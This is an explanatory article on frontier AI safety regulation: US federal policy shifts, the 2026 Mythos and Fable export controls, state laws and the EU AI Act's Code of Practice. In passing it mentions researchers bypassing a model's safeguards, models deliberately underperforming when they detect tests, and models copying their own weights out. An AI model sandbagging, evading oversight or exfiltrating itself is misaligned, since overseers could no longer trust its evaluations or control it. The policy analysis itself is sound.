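# Frontier AI safety rules in the European Union and US states after 2025

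## The claim that China and the West traded places on AI safety

Frontier AI safety rules are laws and official codes that require developers of the most capable general AI models to identify and limit severe risks from those models. The European Union included such rules in its 2024 AI Act. California and New York passed their own laws in 2025, and Illinois did so in 2026. The US federal government has no comparable statute, and since mid-2025 it has tried to stop the states from acting. China regulates AI in more detail than any of them, though mostly for other purposes, and its officials have increasingly written about AI escaping human control. Some commentators conclude that China and the West have traded places, with China coming to stress AI safety after 2024 while the West dropped it (the "reversal claim").

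The rules apply to frontier models, meaning the most capable general AI models of their time. Lawmakers need a test that a developer can apply before it knows what its model will be able to do. Most have settled on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train the model, regardless of chip speed. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The state laws start at 10^26 FLOP, so this model would fall under the EU's strictest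 duties but not under California's law.

The rules mainly require a safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and limiting severe risks. The developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for, what result would cross a threshold, and what it will do if that happens. For example, it might promise not to release any model that gives a novice real help towards a biological weapon until filters block those answers. Companies were writing such plans before any law required them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

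### Safety in Western policy, 2023 to 2025

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI, in October 2023. It required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10^26 FLOP of compute, to notify the government and share their safety test results. State legislators later took their high compute thresholds from the order, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals. At the time of the order, OpenAI was calling for licences for frontier models, and the EU was reworking its draft AI Act to cover them.

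Days after Biden's order, the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which China attended. The governments there declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", and they commissioned the series of scientific assessments that includes the report by Bengio and colleagues. Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS counts 20 signatories.

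China looked like the reluctant party in those years. At the two countries' first high-profile talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, American officials came ready to discuss frontier risks, but Chinese officials steered the conversation to US export controls, according to the magazine article *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* (2026).

The signals from Washington then changed quickly. Yaqi Li sets out the sequence in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*, a 2026 prize essay from China Focus. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office on January 20, 2025. The third summit, which its French hosts had named the AI Action Summit, took place in Paris three weeks later. Its declaration was signed by 61 countries and blocs, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The Cipher Brief's *Expert Q&A at Paris AI Summit*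 quotes Vice-President JD Vance telling the audience, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety"; he offered to talk about AI opportunity instead. That month the British institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI). In June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in December the international network of such institutes also dropped "safety" from its name.

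The Paris summit dismayed people who had hoped the summits would produce results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* described it as "centrally coordination against AI Safety". Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* agreed that the hosts had meant to shift attention away from safety, but warned against concluding that safety was finished, since the consensus on AI had shifted every year since 2022. The name changes call for the same caution, because a new name is weak evidence that an organization's work has changed.

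### The evidence for a Chinese turn

In January 2025 a Chinese vice-premier compared AI to a car that nobody should accelerate without working brakes. The next month the government listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its National Emergency Response Plan, and in April President Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China needed systems for "early risk warning and emergency response". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) collects these documents, along with the safety commitments that 17 Chinese AI companies signed in December 2024. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the launch, alongside the Paris summit, of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a counterpart to the Western safety institutes. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards,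 has issued an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. The second edition made preventing loss of control a principle, and the preface to *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (TC260, 2026) raises the possibility that self-improving AI will exceed human foresight and control. In July 2026 China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 countries. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page account of its Hy4 model with outside evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese developer.

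Much of this is weaker than it sounds. The TC260 framework is guidance, and its principles put promoting AI innovation first. China does have binding rules that require developers to register and test their models, but *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) traces the early ones to the state's wish to control information online. Zhang and colleagues, who want China to do more about catastrophes, acknowledge that the present measures mainly target content and security harms. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, which found that only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. The timing also doesn't fit well with the claim that China and the West traded places, because *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) described the Chinese shift in August 2024, before Trump's re-election.

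### The claim and its premises

Li makes the claim about a debate at the UN Security Council in September 2025, where a White House official rejected global governance of AI and China endorsed multilateral oversight. The China Focus essay calls this "a reversal of the roles each country played just two years earlier". *Who Gets to Write the Rules on AI?* goes further, with China seeming to have become the "default steward" of the technology, although the same article judges Chinese rules on frontier risk inadequate. As an argument, the claim needs three premises:

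1. Washington dropped safety.
2. Washington stands for the West.
3. China took safety up.

The first premise describes what the federal government says better than what it does, since CAISI still tests new models before release. Writers seldom state the second premise. Li and the magazine article both compare the US government with the Chinese one, leaving readers to extend the comparison to the rest of the West. The third premise is partly true, with the reservations above.

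Gregory Kulacki's *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes a president who blocks regulation even by states and cities and presses allies to weaken theirs. If that pressure worked, Washington's position would in effect be everyone's, but it may not have worked. Caixin Global's *As AI risks rise, China and US search for different guardrails* (2026) distinguishes the federal approach from the binding laws of California and New York, and Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* reports that observers in Paris saw a rift between the United States and the EU. The second premise therefore depends on whether the European and state rules have survived.

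### Who can make the rules

In the United States, Congress and the state legislatures can both regulate AI developers. A state law can reach a company based elsewhere if it does business in the state. A valid federal law overrides a state law when the two conflict or when Congress expressly displaces the state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. The president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but not to repeal a state statute. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that overriding the state AI laws generally takes an act of Congress, despite an executive order of December 2025 against them. The president can still have the Justice Department sue a state, or try to withhold federal money.

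Orders are also easy to undo. Biden's lasted less than fifteen months before his successor revoked it with a signature. California's legislators would have to pass a new law to repeal the existing one. The AI Act is harder still to change, because the European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to an amendment. The Act applies directly throughout the EU, and the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.

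### Four degrees of persistence

A rule can formally remain in force without affecting anyone, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of persistence. The last two examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Degree | Example | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the books: lawmakers have adopted the rule and nobody has repealed it | New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, with duties that begin in January 2027 | Official acts, legal texts, drafts and votes |
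| In force: the duties bind developers now | California's S.B. 53, since January 1, 2026 | Starting dates, delays, court orders and pre-emption laws |
| Enforced: an authority uses its powers | A state attorney general sues a developer that has published no safety framework | Investigations, information requests, lawsuits and fines |
| Followed: developers do what the rule requires | A developer runs every test in its safety framework before releasing a model | Studies of what developers publish and do |

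Drafts belong in the first row because legislators can get a bill passed by removing its strongest parts, such as an audit requirement.

The lower rows are harder to interpret. An absence of fines may mean that developers are complying, or that the authority has not investigated. Compliance is also ambiguous, because developers sometimes do what a rule requires for their own reasons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, before California's law took effect, so a framework on a company's website in 2026 is poor evidence of the law's effect. A change in conduct after the duty began would be better evidence, especially at companies that had published nothing before.

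Because the direct record is short, state climate policy and the United Kingdom are useful comparisons. State climate policy has a longer history of conflict with Washington, which helps in judging how long state laws can stay in force. The United Kingdom tests frontier models through AISI without a frontier AI law, so its experience can indicate how much developers will do when no law requires it.

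The same four degrees apply to China. Its model registration system is in force, but regulators use it mostly against non-catastrophic harms. Its guidance on loss of control is not binding, so its effect depends on whether developers choose to follow it. Tencent's report on Hy4 is an early sign that some may do so.

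## What the US federal government dropped, kept and brought back

Since January 2025, President Trump's administration has dropped the language of safety and the main federal rule for frontier AI developers. It kept the office that tests their models but narrowed its job. In June 2026 it also interfered with the release of new models more forcefully than Biden's administration ever had. The premise that Washington dropped safety, which underlies the claim that China and the West traded places, is therefore only partly true.

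### What Trump revoked in 2025

Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued in 2023, consisted mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Only two main parts regulated companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critique of Trump's later policy by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. One was meant to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. The other required companies to report the largest training runs and their safety test results, under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies also had to report how they protected a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. The compute threshold for reporting was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as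 DNA.

The order gave officials no power to delay or block a release. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation to collect the reports every quarter, but Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty to report before the department had finished the regulation.

Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made American "global AI dominance" the aim of policy. It directed agencies to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with the new aim, and it called for an action plan within 180 days. In May 2025 the administration abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a late Biden regulation that would have put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The December 2025 order against state AI laws extended this approach beyond federal rules.

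The language changed even more completely. Vance dismissed AI safety in Paris less than three weeks after Trump signed Executive Order 14179. When the administration released its action plan in July, Trump promised that America would win the AI race it had started, CIO Dive reported. The administration kept this language even after it changed the policy behind it. The order that Trump signed in June 2026 to have dangerous models reviewed before release does not contain the word "safety", though NPR's headline called it an "AI safety order". In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the White House denied any oversight of AI models, saying such "overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

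### Testing continued under another name

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains more than 90 proposed federal actions, most of them about innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. According to the law firm Skadden (2025), one would have the government buy only frontier models that reflect "objective truth" rather than ideological bias. Other proposals resemble the Biden administration's policies. The plan proposes research on interpretability (explaining a model's answers from its internal workings), on controlling AI systems and on making them resistant to attack, because the armed forces cannot rely on systems that nobody understands. It also proposes that CAISI test frontier models for national security risks, including whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It recommends that federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from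 suppliers that screen their orders.

These recommendations placed no obligations on AI developers, but they show that the officials who wrote the plan still considered catastrophic misuse a federal concern six months after the revocation.

CAISI is better evidence, because it has kept doing the work. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with its predecessor in August 2024. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, reports that both companies have offered models for testing before release ever since, and that many other leading developers now do the same. By late May 2026 five companies had agreements, according to the vendor Tech Jacks Solutions. The agreements were voluntary from the start and never depended on the Defense Production Act, so revoking Biden's order did not affect them.

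When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he narrowed its focus to demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The action plan also called for its parent agency to remove misinformation and diversity from its guidance on AI risk. The effect on frontier safety is modest, because CAISI still covers most of the risks addressed in safety frameworks. A more serious limit is that CAISI can test a model but cannot block its release. The James Madison Institute sees this as an advantage, arguing that voluntary testing makes a new "regulatory choke point" unnecessary. OpenAI's blueprint for federal law also lists companies' work with CAISI among the existing building blocks of a frontier safety framework.

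### Mythos and the June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of a new model, Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The announcement alarmed Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). White House staff drafted an order under which the government would examine such models before release. They first considered a review period of 90 days, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. In late May Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to the Associated Press's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Less than two weeks later he signed a version with a 30-day review period.

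That order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. Most of it concerns the defence of government computers and critical infrastructure. Section 3 sets out the review of models, which works in this way:

1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified set of tests for how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
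2. A developer that chooses to take part asks the government whether a model it is building would qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

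The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many summaries count them from its public release. The government and selected companies could therefore have a model for more than 30 days before the public gets it. Section 3 ends by stating that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

According to the trade site PPC Land, this arrangement closely mirrors the requirement Trump revoked 17 months earlier. Both give the government early knowledge of powerful models, but they differ in most other respects. A third measure, which the Commerce Department imposed ten days after the June order, differs from both.

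| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2, 2026 | Commerce directive, June 12, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | More than 10^26 FLOP of training compute | Cyber abilities above a classified threshold | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Developer's duty | Report on training, security and test results | None; access is voluntary | Get a licence before any foreign person has access |
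| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | The president's general authority | Export control law |
| Public text | Yes | The order, but not the threshold or the detailed framework | No |
| Duration | Less than 15 months | Open-ended | 18 days |

### Eighteen days of export controls

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with safeguards that made it fit for public use. An American company, apparently Amazon, then told senior officials that researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards, which would give users access to the model's full hacking abilities.

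The Commerce Department responded with an "is-informed letter", a notice to one company that particular exports need a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable and Mythos models. This included its own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It could not separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

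The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown points out that the department had never before treated an AI model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. In opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised companies that letting foreigners use software remotely, without transferring code, is not an export, and this is how people use Fable. One provision cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement applied to every foreigner. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the export regulations were a strained fit, and the department probably could not easily have found a better route within them. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive.

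On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which allowed Anthropic to supply it to American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The company had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, but it is unclear which of them satisfied the officials. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the directive and that no such review had been needed (S&P Global, 2026).

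### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

On June 26, while the controls were still in place, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models. The company had already shown the government what they could do, and at the government's request it released them only to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called this "bad news", since the company had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release, and OpenAI launched the models the next day. Google also gave the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

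These steps came before the voluntary framework existed. A White House official told reporters that the administration had completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) adds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The administration showed the result to companies but did not publish it, so outsiders know about it largely from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but not open models, whose weights anyone can download. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". A month later, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that one source paraphrased the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean", and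 that people in the industry were still unsure who would review their models.

More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right asked the White House to release the text of its AI framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued on September 1, seeking the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the scheme, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). Protect Democracy and the government agreed that month on which documents the government would look for. On October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records and would release none of them.

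However, the government had to list the records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes them. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated July 31. Another 28 are messages sent to AI companies between June 25 and September 17 that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. For the legal authority, the government pointed only to a draft executive order from May, with discussion between its lawyers. The messages are the best public evidence that official clearance continued through the summer, well after the emergency over Fable had ended.

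### Whether this amounts to licensing

Conner argues that it does. He writes that "no single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one", because the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published on the legal site Lawfare in October, repeats the charge and points out how little anyone outside the scheme knows about it, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That is a practical question for Europe, because the European Commission had confirmed its own agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos the day before Trump signed the June order.

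People on the right made the same argument before Conner did, so Conner's politics do not explain it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, recalls a prediction made when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would become compulsory preapproval. By June 26, with Fable withdrawn and GPT-5.6 restricted, the author considered the prediction correct.

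Under an ordinary licensing system, such as the one for new medicines, a company needs permission before it sells a product, an authority decides by a known standard, and selling without permission brings a penalty. Conner has a good case that companies needed permission in June and July. Anthropic was under an actual licence requirement, and OpenAI held back a finished product until officials agreed to its launch. The evidence for the months since then is weaker, because the 28 messages are about which partners could use a model early, and nothing in the government's list shows officials deciding whether a public launch could go ahead.

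Developers may learn from the NSA whether a model counts as covered, but the order sets no test that a covered model has to pass before release. If a standard exists, it is secret. In practice, officials seem to have negotiated each case.

The penalty is the most contested part of the framework. Conner reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every developer, and infers that OpenAI had it in mind when it agreed to delay GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement came exactly two weeks after the directive, which supports his inference. But Mayer Brown describes the directive as a response to a flaw in a model already on sale, and there is no sign that Anthropic had refused a review. No developer is publicly known to have turned down a request under the framework, so outsiders don't know what would happen to one that did.

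The order disclaims any mandate, but Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, argues that the government can impose one through its purchasing contracts. The lawyers on Mondaq write that participation "may prove closer to de facto mandatory", because a company that stays out risks harm to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

"Licensing in practice" therefore fairly describes what happened to two companies in the summer of 2026, but it is too strong for the arrangement as a whole, which exempts open models and has no known standard for approval. The administration has shown that it can stop a release when it is alarmed, and that large developers will cooperate to avoid this.

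### Whether secret intervention counts as safety policy

Federal action to stop a model may have little to do with safety rules as the EU and the states understand them, which tell every developer in advance what it must do and let outsiders check whether it has done so. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes federal conduct as a "shadow AI policy" of company-by-company interventions. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing, because the government acted after release and without any agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic objected on similar grounds. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

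The voluntary half of the policy covers only companies that choose to cooperate. A Just Security article that approves of the classified tests argues that a voluntary scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". Such a scheme cannot constrain a company that is reckless or changes its mind about cooperating.

Another problem is that the tests in the June order measure only cyber abilities. A model that could help to design a pathogen, or that tended to escape its developer's control, would not qualify under the order unless it was also good at hacking. The framework's reference to national security risks may be broader, but a news report that quoted the AI Now Institute concluded from the leaks that the framework does not seem to address many core safety concerns. The framework also sets no public standard for reporting incidents, whereas the EU's AI Act requires developers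 of the most powerful models to report serious ones to regulators.

In the administration's defence, it acted to prevent serious harm from AI, whatever it called the policy. Large cyberattacks are among the main dangers that safety frameworks address. The administration also accepted real harm to American companies. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could slow innovation and hand a victory to Chinese rivals, the outcome that people who describe AI as a race fear most. If the administration had cared only about winning that race, it would have left Fable on sale.

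Secrecy has some justification too. A published list of the hacking tasks used to judge a model dangerous would help hackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on those tasks. Tech Policy Press accepts that a classified assessment of a model's abilities could trigger review, provided the government pairs it with wider tests, incident reporting and a way to update the criteria. The same article notes that developers can avoid a published compute threshold by training just under it, or by improving a model afterwards with too little extra compute to cross it. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

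This defence is enough to reject the simple claim that Washington dropped safety, but the interventions still do not amount to a safety rule. The June order is still in force but binds no developer. The export directive did bind one, and officials enforced it within hours, but it is no longer in force. As of late 2026, the public record contains no federal duty to test a frontier model, write a safety framework or report an accident. The federal government remains concerned about catastrophic misuse, above all by hackers, and is ready to act on it case by case.

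### Intent and durability

The administration's motives in June 2026 were disputed, and its official acts are poor evidence of them. It had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department began trying to designate the company a "supply chain risk" after a quarrel over military use of its models. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute suspected that the priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic" (quoted in R Street Institute, *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, 2026). Transformer also found it hard to tell whether the administration was acting out of concern about safety or dislike of the company.

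The treatment of OpenAI counts against the simplest version of that suspicion. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, even though the company had signed a contract with the Defense Department while Anthropic was in dispute with the department. But OpenAI received a request before its launch and could negotiate, while Anthropic received an order after its launch and had an hour and a half to obey. Hostility could explain this difference, but so could the different risks, since Fable was already in public hands with a known flaw. The directive's text would help settle the matter only if it set out the technical findings behind the decision. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not made the document public.

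It is also unclear from these acts how long the new policy will last. Trump approved pre-release review less than 17 months after revoking a reporting duty, and he hesitated until days before approving it. The framework rests on an executive order, as Biden's reporting duty did, and CAISI's testing depends on the goodwill of both the companies and the government. According to another article in Just Security, any attempt to make the review compulsory without a statute would immediately be challenged in court. The customer's lawsuit over the export directive was the obvious test case, but Lutnick withdrew the directive before a court had ruled, and a judge may now find nothing left to decide. The department could then use the same power again without a ruling on whether it is legal.

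Only Congress could make the arrangement more permanent, but by early December 2026 it had passed none of the bills that would regulate frontier models or give the government explicit power to restrict them.

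## What the EU rules require of the most advanced models

Unlike the US federal government, the European Union has a statute that covers frontier models, the AI Act. It sets out the main duties in four short clauses. The much longer Code of Practice describes one way to meet those duties, and most leading Western developers have signed it.

### Which models the Act covers

The Act sets duties for all general-purpose models and imposes stricter ones only on the small group that pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

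Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, a model can be classed among the most advanced in two ways. It can have "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it judges the model's abilities or impact to be equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. A developer that stops training just short of the threshold may therefore still be subject to the rules.

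Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total. Each trillion tokens of training data adds 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the model crosses the threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens. But a company planning a training run this large knows the total before it starts, so it should normally notify the Commission around the time training begins.

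The developer can argue in its notification that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to base the argument on what the model can do, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission is not persuaded, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, even if the developer is based outside Europe. The European Commission's *Article 53* exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork, unless their model poses systemic risk.

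The threshold may become outdated. When the European Commission explained it in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), only a handful of companies were building models with systemic risk. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update it or to consider models' abilities as well as compute. A year later, the figure in the Act was still 10^25.

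### The four duties

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the duties in full. A developer of a model with systemic risk must:

1. evaluate the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce the systemic risks that could arise at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
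3. keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
4. protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

Developers of the most advanced models must also meet the Article 53 duties that apply to every developer of general-purpose models, which include keeping technical documentation, having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data.

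Article 55 doesn't specify which risks count, how much cybersecurity is adequate or how many days make a delay undue, and it doesn't mention safety frameworks. A company could satisfy one reading of these clauses and fail another. The Code exists largely to reduce that ambiguity.

### Signing as a way to comply

Independent experts drafted the Code over nine months, with comments from companies and civil society, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission and a board of member-state representatives endorsed the Code on August 1, and the duties began to apply to new models the next day. Models already on the market have until August 2, 2027. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

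Signing the Code is voluntary. Under Article 55, developers may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard that the Commission has requested from a European standards body. Developers who follow neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Latham & Watkins note that the AI Office can still fine a signatory, although it will take the company's commitments into account when it sets the amount. A harmonised standard would offer firmer protection, because under the Act developers who meet one are presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

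The Code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. The chapter contains ten commitments. To see how they work, suppose that the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model has signed the Code.

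### From the framework to the release decision

The developer first writes or updates its safety framework. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. In the framework, the developer must state when during training it will run quick tests, what level of risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as the model becomes more capable. It must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached.

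The framework must also describe whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to release a model, and by what process. This requirement has become more significant since the Code appeared. It would seem to require a signatory that delays a launch at the White House's request, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, to explain to the AI Office how such requests work.

The developer next identifies the risks. Four are compulsory for every model:

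- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The provider must also consider a wider range of possible harms, including harms to fundamental rights and public health, and decide which, if any, are systemic risks for the model. For each systemic risk it identifies, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur.

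The evaluations then test whether the model could do what those scenarios require of it. Because a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless, the Code says testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skilfully as the people who might misuse it could. They must also guard against the model deliberately doing badly because it has detected a test. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

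The developer judges the results against risk tiers that it defined in its framework. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above the model's present level. For biological weapons, a developer might define one tier as giving useful help to trained biologists and the next as enabling novices to complete the hardest steps. The developer then applies a safety margin, since its tests may have missed something and users may find ways around its safeguards. It may proceed only if it concludes that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must withhold or restrict the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

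This is the strongest commitment in the chapter because it covers continued development as well as release. Its weakness is that the developer sets the tiers, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. The developer must justify all of this to the AI Office but does not need the office's permission to launch.

### Security, the model report and outside evaluators

The security commitment protects a model's weights, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer has to name the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include outside groups roughly equal to ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million, and insiders, which under the Code include AI models that might copy themselves out. The developer has to plan for a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more, only if it expects to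 be attacked by one. The commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The developer should give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the day the model is released. In the report, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It includes all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so that officials can examine the model's behaviour directly. The developer also describes how it expects to develop the model over the next six months.

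A developer that the AI Office thinks is acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. The public may therefore have a model for three weeks before officials see all the evidence. Developers may also redact whatever national security laws require them to withhold, so an American company might have to leave out the results of the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026.

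Outside evaluators are meant to compensate for the developer's conflict of interest. They must be financially independent of the company, and it must give them adequate access, time and information. The Code allows two exceptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must know the reference model well, foresee no materially different way for the new one to cause harm, and find that it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
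- The developer has searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks.

Under the first exception, a model released before the Code's publication can serve as a reference even if it has not gone through the full assessment. But a new frontier model normally beats its predecessors on benchmarks, so this exception mostly benefits smaller models. The second exception matters more for frontier models, because few people outside the companies may be qualified to test for a given risk.

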